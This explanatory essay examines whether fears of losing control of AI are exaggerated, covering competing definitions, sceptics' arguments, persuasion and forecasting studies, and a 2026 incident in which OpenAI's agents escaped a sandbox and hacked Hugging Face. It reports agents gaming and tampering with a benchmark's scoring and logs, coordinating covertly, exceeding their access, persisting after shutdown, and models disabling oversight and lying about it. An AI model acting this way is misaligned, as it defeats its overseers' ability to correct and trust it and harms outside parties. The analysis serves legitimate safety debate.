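# Are fears of losing control of AI exaggerated today, and does the direction developers choose matter more?

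## What does it mean to lose control of AI, and what exactly is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, such as running code or using websites, with little human intervention. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, but an agent with access to the mailbox can send the email, read the reply and book the meeting, and nobody sees these steps unless they choose to look. This change has strengthened an old worry that people could lose control of the machines they build.

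Some researchers and commentators call the fear of losing control of AI exaggerated for the systems that exist today, and think it draws attention to the wrong problem. Others answer that the danger depends on the direction of AI. Direction here means the purposes and users that companies and governments build and deploy AI for, and how much autonomy they give it, as distinct from how fast it advances. Many people hold parts of both views, and much of the dispute comes from using "control" and "exaggerated" in more than one sense.

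Developers have two broad ways to control an AI agent. Alignment means making the system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Containment means limiting the system from outside, through isolation, restricted access, monitoring and shutdown, so that it stays harmless even if alignment fails. A bank uses both approaches when it tries to hire honest cashiers and also counts the till. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as sufficient but not necessary for control, since good enough safety measures might contain even a misaligned system. It adds that the measures needed depend on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice for a very capable one. It also matters whose control is at stake. When a model refuses a user's request because of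 its training, the developer keeps control while the user loses some.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Agents sometimes take unsanctioned actions, meaning that they go beyond what their operators authorised, but such an action is not in itself a loss of control. If an agent deletes a folder that nobody asked it to touch, and the operator can revoke its access and restore the backup, this is a failure, perhaps an expensive one, but the operator is still in control.

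### Active and passive loss of control

The condition about regaining control comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its definition requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead requires regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where people could regain control, but only with severe losses. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the Code covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not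 they could regain it. For example, a model that its operators were unable to shut down for one afternoon would meet the Code's definition but neither of the report's.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. A deviation is low on both. Bounded loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and strict loss of control is severe and lasting. The deleted folder is a deviation. Anyone who calls the fear exaggerated presumably means strict loss of control, and should specify that.

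Bengio's two editions also distinguish types of loss of control by how they come about. In active loss of control, the AI system itself acts to undermine human oversight. The 2025 edition borrows a researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. This requires no malice or fear of death, since almost any goal is easier to reach when no overseer can interrupt. The same edition describes a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only while its owner is home. A system able to tell when people are watching could similarly learn from its training to behave well only then, so tests would show only good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report small laboratory examples of models undermining oversight. Models instructed to achieve a goal "at all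 costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about it when researchers confronted them. The settings were artificial, and models that behave this way in them usually fail in basic ways or give themselves away.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight because they defer to the system or cannot keep up with it. For example, a loan officer might review a program's recommendations and occasionally overrule them in the first month. She finds that the program is usually right, and her queue grows. Two years later she approves two hundred loans a day and could not explain any of them. The office can still turn the program off, but nobody there knows enough to decide when to do so.

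There is some evidence for the conditions that could lead to this. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task, in which people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already liked AI. They also cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support. Neither result amounts to a loss of control, but they show habits and skills wearing down, which is how the lending office got into its position. Firms and governments may also delegate more than they would like in order to stay ahead of a rival.

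Most research is about active loss of control. Both editions of Bengio's report concentrate on it, and Uuk and colleagues leave the passive kind out of their review. The evidence people cite on loss of control is therefore nearly always about machines that resist, and it has little bearing on the lending office.

### Control of the machine, or of what people care about

All of these definitions concern control over an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that this starts in the wrong place. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, they point out, and influence over things is worth having only because it helps people get what they want. They therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise,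 however reliably it arrives.)

On their account, being in control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and goals that are shared by the people and systems under one's control. AI can break any of these without taking charge of anything. One of their examples is a court swamped by AI-generated fake evidence. A judge can examine one forged document carefully, but a thousand at once exceed the court's capacity, and it can no longer serve its purpose. This happens even though no AI system has evaded anyone and every system involved would have stopped on command.

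Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control has long existed, even in AI well below superhuman level. This conclusion rests on their broad definition, which also covers a racing driver whose steering column breaks and an airline chatbot that offers discounts against company policy. It drops the narrow definition's condition about recovering control, which is most of what makes the narrow definition frightening. Still, the broad definition explains how two people can disagree about whether control of the same systems is slipping, because one is asking whether the machine would stop if told to and the other whether people can still achieve what they set out to do.

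In their framework, control always belongs to someone, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

### From Turing to Acemoglu

The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk, unpublished until 1996, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He pointed to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, though *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that the machines in the novel never do so. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the statistician I. J. Good voiced similar concerns. The worry grew again when some researchers came to believe that highly capable AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. Its most prominent public expression is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI,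 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how extinction would happen, or whether the danger came from the machines or from their owners.

Daron Acemoglu (2024), a Nobel-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* that the debate treats AI as a person and so worries about the machine's values, when what matters is who controls the technology, what they want and which rules bind them. No amount of safety research, he argued, would have stopped a man from using his car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. He then considered the year before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Humans, say a "Corporation X", must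 still be in charge then, with AI almost as powerful as AGI and the freedom to use it for any purpose, including destroying democracy. The threat that others expect from AGI would therefore arrive before AGI does, and perfect alignment would not remove it, because the aligned system would serve Corporation X.

### What each side is claiming

Calling the fear exaggerated can mean that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control, which is an empirical claim. The 2025 report recorded that experts agreed existing systems posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still saw no immediate risk, but they wrote before that summer's incidents, in which agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

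The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that an uncontrollable system would need, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. No property was graded above "weakly plausible", and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned against models having it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so the low grades don't help his employer's case. But the grades measure the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, so a low grade is not good evidence that systems lack a property. The models studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no study scored high on whether its results carry over to real use. The reviewers suspect that no responsible researcher could run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties.

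The same phrase can also express a forecast that systems will not be able to do this soon. According to the 2025 edition, nobody can rule out sufficient capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but they are unlikely if it is slower. Acemoglu, who thought it highly unlikely that AI was on the path to AGI, accepts the forecast.

The phrase can also be a judgement about attention, meaning that the fear is an unhelpful frame whether or not it is true. Someone could accept that loss of control is possible and still think that talking about it does more harm than good. This claim neither follows from the first two nor depends on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to an earlier Acemoglu piece, argues against moving directly between these claims by drawing a parallel with climate change, where hurricanes and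 wildfires today are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. The logic is right, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that time and political attention are scarce and that this fear gets more than its share.

The counterargument also combines two claims. The first is that risk depends on what people build AI for and where they deploy it. The second is that identifiable people are responsible for those choices. Acemoglu makes this second claim in a later essay, *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, where he calls outcomes "matters of choice, not fate". The second claim does not follow from the first, because risk could depend entirely on deployment even if competition left each company little choice.

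| | Risk depends on what AI is built and deployed for | Identifiable people are responsible for those choices |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems cannot do it | Compatible, if the claim names the deployments it covers | Compatible |
| They will not be able to soon | Conflict, if the forecast ignores how people will use the systems | Compatible |
| The fear is an unhelpful frame | Disputed: each side uses this claim as support | Compatible, and critics often offer it as a reason |

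The entries in the right-hand column don't conflict. People who fear losing control of AI can hold a company responsible for giving a badly aligned agent unrestricted access to a power grid, and people who dismiss that fear can still hold the company responsible for how it uses an obedient agent.

Claims that AI cannot escape human control now, or will not soon, are a problem only when people treat them as facts about a model in isolation. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opening. An agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself to new machines, while a customer service chatbot could not. The first claim may therefore be true of the chatbot and false of the same model with more permissions. The second is partly a prediction about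 what companies will connect the model to, so anyone who thinks the direction developers choose matters has to reject a forecast that ignores those decisions.

The sharpest disagreement is over attention, and there both camps start from the same premise. For Acemoglu, since everything depends on who deploys AI and why, the machine's own behaviour is the wrong thing to watch. Bengio and colleagues take the dependence on deployment as a reason to ask which systems should get which permissions, and loss of control is one of the things they want those decisions to prevent. On some measures the two agendas coincide. Keeping agents out of critical infrastructure serves both. They come apart over money and political effort, for instance between research on alignment and the antitrust action against dominant platforms that Acemoglu recommends. (He is also listed as a senior adviser to the 2026 report,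 alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement.)

Doubting one kind of loss also doesn't commit anyone to a view on the other. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* dismisses the fear of extinction but warns that people will become dependent on AI to the point of "domestication", which is passive loss of control. Acemoglu's own scenario would also count as loss of control under the definition Chin and colleagues propose, because the citizens have lost control to Corporation X.

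Acemoglu's thought experiment shows that the danger from powerful people with powerful AI arrives no later than the danger from AGI itself. It does not show that the danger from AGI is small, and it assumes that the systems before T are "non-autonomous". If systems become autonomous before AGI, Acemoglu defines T as the day that happens. This seemed like a technicality in 2024. If the agents now on sale count as autonomous, T has already passed, and the owners of AI are no longer the only concern.

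## Why do some researchers say the fear is exaggerated, and do their arguments hold?

Acemoglu plays down the behaviour of AI systems because he thinks their owners matter more. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor are calm for another reason, which concerns how an AI system would gain power. They explain it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Other sceptics argue that a catastrophe would need too many things to go wrong, that machines have no wish to take over, or that today's systems are too weak.

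### Can people keep capability from turning into power?

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, but they compare it with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform economies over decades. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats "valid things to worry about". He argued that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable system and its effects on the world, good or bad.

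Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, focus on the wrong property and should focus instead on power, the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, the fear of losing control assumes that greater capability gives AI systems power and that this power then puts them beyond control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so preventing a loss of control requires blocking one of these two steps. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they hope alignment will make that power safe. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and think people can withhold power from AI systems.

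Their methods mostly come from older kinds of engineering. Suppose a company has an agent pay its invoices. The company can let the agent see the invoices and nothing else, halt all payments automatically when the daily total passes a limit, keep every transfer reversible for a day, and have auditors check a sample. None of this depends on what the agent is trying to do. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every payment, because that person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses business to a rival who skips the step. They expect the market to do much of the work, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. (They leave military AI out of their analysis.)

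This shows that people can withhold power, but not that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", and expect the resulting risks to deter companies. That works where a failure is visible and everyone knows whose product failed, as with the self-driving car company Cruise, which fell behind partly because it lost its licence. They admit that it has not worked for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. Passive loss of control looks much more like the social media case, because no single day's approvals in the lending office would make the news.

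The argument also depends on the people who guard access being hard to fool. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the control problem is far more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, and especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern. They believe trained people in many fields are already close to the limit of what anyone could do, because chance determines the rest. As tests that could prove them wrong, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

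They concede that chess is an exception, and that a person playing alongside a chess program can now hardly do better than defer to it. This exception matters more than they acknowledge, because if other fields follow chess, people with AI will still match AI, but only by deferring to it, which is how passive loss of control begins.

### The prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared skilled human persuaders with AI in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without learning which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid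 hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any moment of their earlier conversations, but the AI still moved ratings 4.1 points further than they did.

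The AI systems' advantage came from speed. They answered almost at once with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one, predicted how far people's views moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

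These results match only part of the prediction. The humans lost despite being trained, motivated and well prepared, but the prediction was about people acting against their own interest, and people give up nothing by changing a survey rating. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

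Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to this type of evidence a year earlier, when they discussed a study in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity anyway, so such a test is a poor guide to whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The objection is stronger when only a pound is at stake. The prediction will remain unsettled until someone runs a better test, one that asks people to give up something they badly want to keep.

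The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. This is reassuring for elections but less so for oversight, because an administrator needs to stay convinced only long enough to unlock an account.

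These experiments weakened the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the limits of human speed are irrelevant in most areas, and gave persuasion as an example of a task that trained people already did almost as well as possible. But speed accounted for the whole gap in the experiments. Someone who oversees an agent by reading its long, quick and confident reports on its own work is in much the same position as the participants, though the researchers did not test overseers and their participants were talking to strangers.

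### The prediction about forecasting

On September 5th 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours. The Cup is a loose test of the prediction, though. Anyone could enter, so the human forecasters were not necessarily the best available. The questions mixed politics with oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak, and the contest covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such wins to exhibition results. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious motive to play down AI's success.

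In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' results on a forecasting benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated statistically from them, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that these superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection is directly relevant to a prediction that singled out teams.

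*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a closer test. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
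| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. The results therefore still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the bots have caught up with a trained team but have not clearly passed it. If chance limits performance to about the level trained people have already reached, the bots should stay about level in the coming seasons. If they win by a clear margin, the limit was higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Two close seasons are not enough to tell which is true.

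Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that, according to researchers in the field, AI remains worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions. An ordinary question asks whether a party will win an election, while a conditional one asks how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Planning consists largely of conditional forecasts, because a planner has to compare what would follow from each available action. An AI system trying to gain power would therefore need to be good at them.

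### A long chain of steps

A separate reason for calm is that a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong one after another, and a long sequence of uncertain events is usually improbable.

Suppose losing control of AI takes five steps. Developers build a system capable enough to defeat human oversight. The system pursues something they did not intend. Someone gives it broad access. Nobody notices in time that it is working against its overseers. Finally, every attempt to regain control fails. If each step has a 50% chance, multiplying the five chances gives a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that all of them happen.

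That calculation is correct only if each 50% already takes the earlier steps into account, and people who estimate the steps one at a time rarely manage this. The steps tend to share causes. A developer in a hurry tests less, grants access sooner and watches less closely afterwards. In an example with two equally likely worlds, each step has an 80% chance in the careless world and a 20% chance in the careful one. Averaged over the two worlds, every step still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, in the careless world and almost zero in the careful one. The average is about 16%, roughly five times the original answer.

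The system can also link the steps. A system that could persuade a tester to approve it could probably also persuade an operator to ignore an alarm.

A single chain also covers only one way for things to go wrong. People might lose control to an agent that copies itself, to one that manipulates the staff of a single company, or through a slow handover that nobody resists. If four such routes each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 12%. If all four instead depended on whether the world was careless or careful, as described above, that chance would be about 40%.

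Sceptics can lower the figure just as easily. If they split each of the five steps into two and give all ten a 50% chance, they get less than 0.1%. The result depends mostly on how someone divides the argument into steps and how strongly they think the steps are connected, and no one has measured those connections.

The chain is more useful as a guide to building defences. Engineers can make its steps independent, so that one mistake does not lead to the next. Partly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the model, in hardened infrastructure and ordinary cybersecurity. If a hospital requires a physical key for any change to its systems, that requirement holds even if a model has completely deceived the company that trained it. More safeguards of this type would bring the true figure closer to the sceptic's 3%.

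### Machines without drives

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that people project their own instincts onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced the urge to dominate to evolution, which rewarded animals that survived and outcompeted their rivals. AI did not evolve that way, so it can be intelligent without wanting power. It also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which they can stop supplying.

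The best reply is that a goal can lead a machine to resist being switched off even if it has no drive to survive, as with the coffee-fetching machine. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off midway. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without penalty. Disabling the switch therefore raises its expected score, even though the score gives no credit for survival.

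Its developers could subtract a penalty for touching the switch, and any penalty above 0.2 would make disabling it a net loss. This works only if they notice. With a penalty of 1 and overseers who catch the agent one time in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1, so disabling the switch again raises the agent's expected reward. Training then rewards the agent for behaving when it is likely to be watched, as with the scolded dog.

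Developers build real agents by training language models on huge amounts of human text and then training them to complete tasks, and nothing guarantees that the result maximises any score. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rewarding a system for a single objective over a long period is notorious for such failures. Their example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle the same targets forever instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world.

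Events in the summer of 2026 have made that harder to believe. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers, reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents didn't need a desire to survive to do this. They were after information about a score, and they were effective enough to get into another company's systems.

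Narayanan and Kapoor's original answer to stories of this kind relies on how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that is told to make paperclips consumes the world's resources to do so. They argue that such a system would have had to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would go back for redesign. This argument works well for a system that takes orders too literally and doesn't hide it, but a system that recognises a trial and behaves well until it has more access would pass all these tests.

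Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, whereas a fraud investigator can't look inside a suspect's mind, and better AI also improves the tools for catching deceptive AI. Much of the disagreement about active loss of control is about whether detection will keep pace with deception. The evidence so far is mixed. Bengio's second report found that models that undermined oversight in laboratories usually gave themselves away, but researchers wouldn't know about any cases they failed to detect.

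AI's dependence on people makes sudden extinction much less plausible, because a system that destroyed its suppliers would soon stop working, at least until machines could run power stations and chip factories by themselves. But it does little to rule out a lasting loss of control, because the people who keep a system running need not be the people who oversee it. Money can buy computing power and human labour, and AI systems can already earn some. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has an AI that bets on prediction markets, and the Hindustan Times reported that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% in about three months. The company owns the account and can close it. But as a business comes to rely on such income, it would lose more money by closing the account, and it begins to depend on the AI as well.

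### Too weak for now

The simplest argument that the fear is exaggerated is that today's systems could not escape control if they tried. Experts agreed on this in Bengio's first report, but they were judging models that companies have since replaced several times. The second report made a similar judgement, but that was before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Even if the claim is true of current systems, it doesn't follow that people can wait to build safeguards. Suppose that safeguards take three years to build, and that dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in two, five or ten years. If work starts today, the safeguards are ready in time in two of the three cases. If it starts three years from now, they are ready in only one. Waiting is safe only if the delay plus the building time is shorter than the time left, which nobody knows.

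Claims that AI is too weak to fear can go out of date quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argued in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, its author judged that this had probably been true when he wrote it and no longer was. In Metaculus's contests, bots went from their worst defeat against human forecasters to near equality within about a year.

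The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a slower doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter standard of 80% success. In its May 2026 update, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A full month of human work is between three and four doublings beyond that. If the trend continued, AI would reach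 that length in about ten months at METR's pace, or fourteen at a doubling every four months.

There are good reasons not to rely on those dates. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The measure also requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is too unreliable for uses such as a bank's payments system, and it does not show whether a model could evade its overseers. Tests of this kind need tasks that someone can score, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that matters most. The trend is still strong evidence against assuming that AI's current limitations will all remain in two years.

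Narayanan and Kapoor answer the timing argument differently. They count the time available for safeguards from when organisations deploy a capability in consequential work, which they expect to happen slowly. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of real-world learning had to be safe enough to attempt. If hospitals and power companies are as cautious about agents, safeguards will have time to catch up. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and slow adoption by customers offers no protection from a developer's own experiments.

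Urgency does not justify every early measure, because safeguards designed too soon may not suit the AI that is eventually built. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish policies that help however AI develops, such as incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection, from policies that help in one future and do damage in another. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be normal technology, the restriction concentrates power and exposes everyone to a flaw in any of those few models. The timing argument is a strong reason to start with the first group of policies now, but it is not enough on its own to decide whether to adopt the second.

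### How far the experts differ

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of catastrophe at more than 10% within a decade. He and Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as normal technology, can both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe what they see as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the median outcome contains no catastrophe. A reader could accept their entire account of the median outcome and still want to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe.

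Some of the disagreement may come from whether people treat the steps in the chain as independent. Five independent steps give 3%, the same steps give 16% when they fail together, and Hubinger's figure falls between the two. Two people could agree about every step and still end up on opposite sides of 10% if only one of them expects a developer who is careless about testing to be careless about access and monitoring as well.

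Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any number on this risk. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) and repeated it in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of a future one, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. Forecasting contests don't solve this problem, because the Metaculus Cup rewards skill over about four months, and neither people nor bots have a tested record on unprecedented events ten years away.

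The objection is right that the estimates are imprecise, and this applies equally to very low ones. But governments still have to judge how likely the problem is, because one that spends nothing on it is also acting on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that remain useful if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, which lets decision-makers act without agreeing on a probability.

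They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a leading aim of policy, by funding research and monitoring how people use AI systems and how the systems fail. Many people who fear loss of control would support that. The comparison fails in one respect, because an asteroid stays on its course while astronomers measure it, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a reassuring result about one model may not hold for the next.

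## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show that control is being lost?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in.

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published long accounts of what happened, and many smaller incidents have come to light at OpenAI and Anthropic. These accounts and incidents are the best evidence so far on whether developers can control the agents they build.

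### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been running its agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can find a security weakness in software and write a working attack. The agents were supposed to do this in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure how capable they were without them. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed.

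In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to May. An agent in training had received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it kept looking for a way to complete the task long after that was hopeless. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in an internal service meant for software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. OpenAI had never intended its agents to communicate in this way.

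Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the benchmark but advised that the tests could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents left the test environment again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

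METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their findings therefore leave out both the origins of the board in May and what the agents later did to OpenAI itself.

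*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents discovered a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, although the first explanation was that they were looking for the answers to the test. An agent that is only looking for answers can stop once it has them, but these agents were trying to pass off cheating as real work, which is closer to undermining oversight.

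About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which one agent recognised that another was probably uploading malicious data and refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's own account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

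On 19 July OpenAI received the alert that exposed all this. Agents had gained administrator control over part of the company's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different model and had used material left behind by earlier agents to get back in. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the benchmark and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more copy still running.

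### Did OpenAI lose control?

The incident does not show a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and did so. OpenAI's account of its response describes no agent trying to prevent the shutdown, which took days only because there was so much to find. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the incident comes closest to a bounded loss of control, which is severe but possible to interrupt.

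But for twelve days after the agents got out again on 8 July, OpenAI did not know they were out, so its ability to stop them was of little use. The European Union defines loss of control by whether people can reliably direct or shut down a model, and that definition fits this period better than the stricter ones. The agents also acted against the limits on them, so this was the active kind of loss, though they were pursuing a score and showed no sign of wanting independence.

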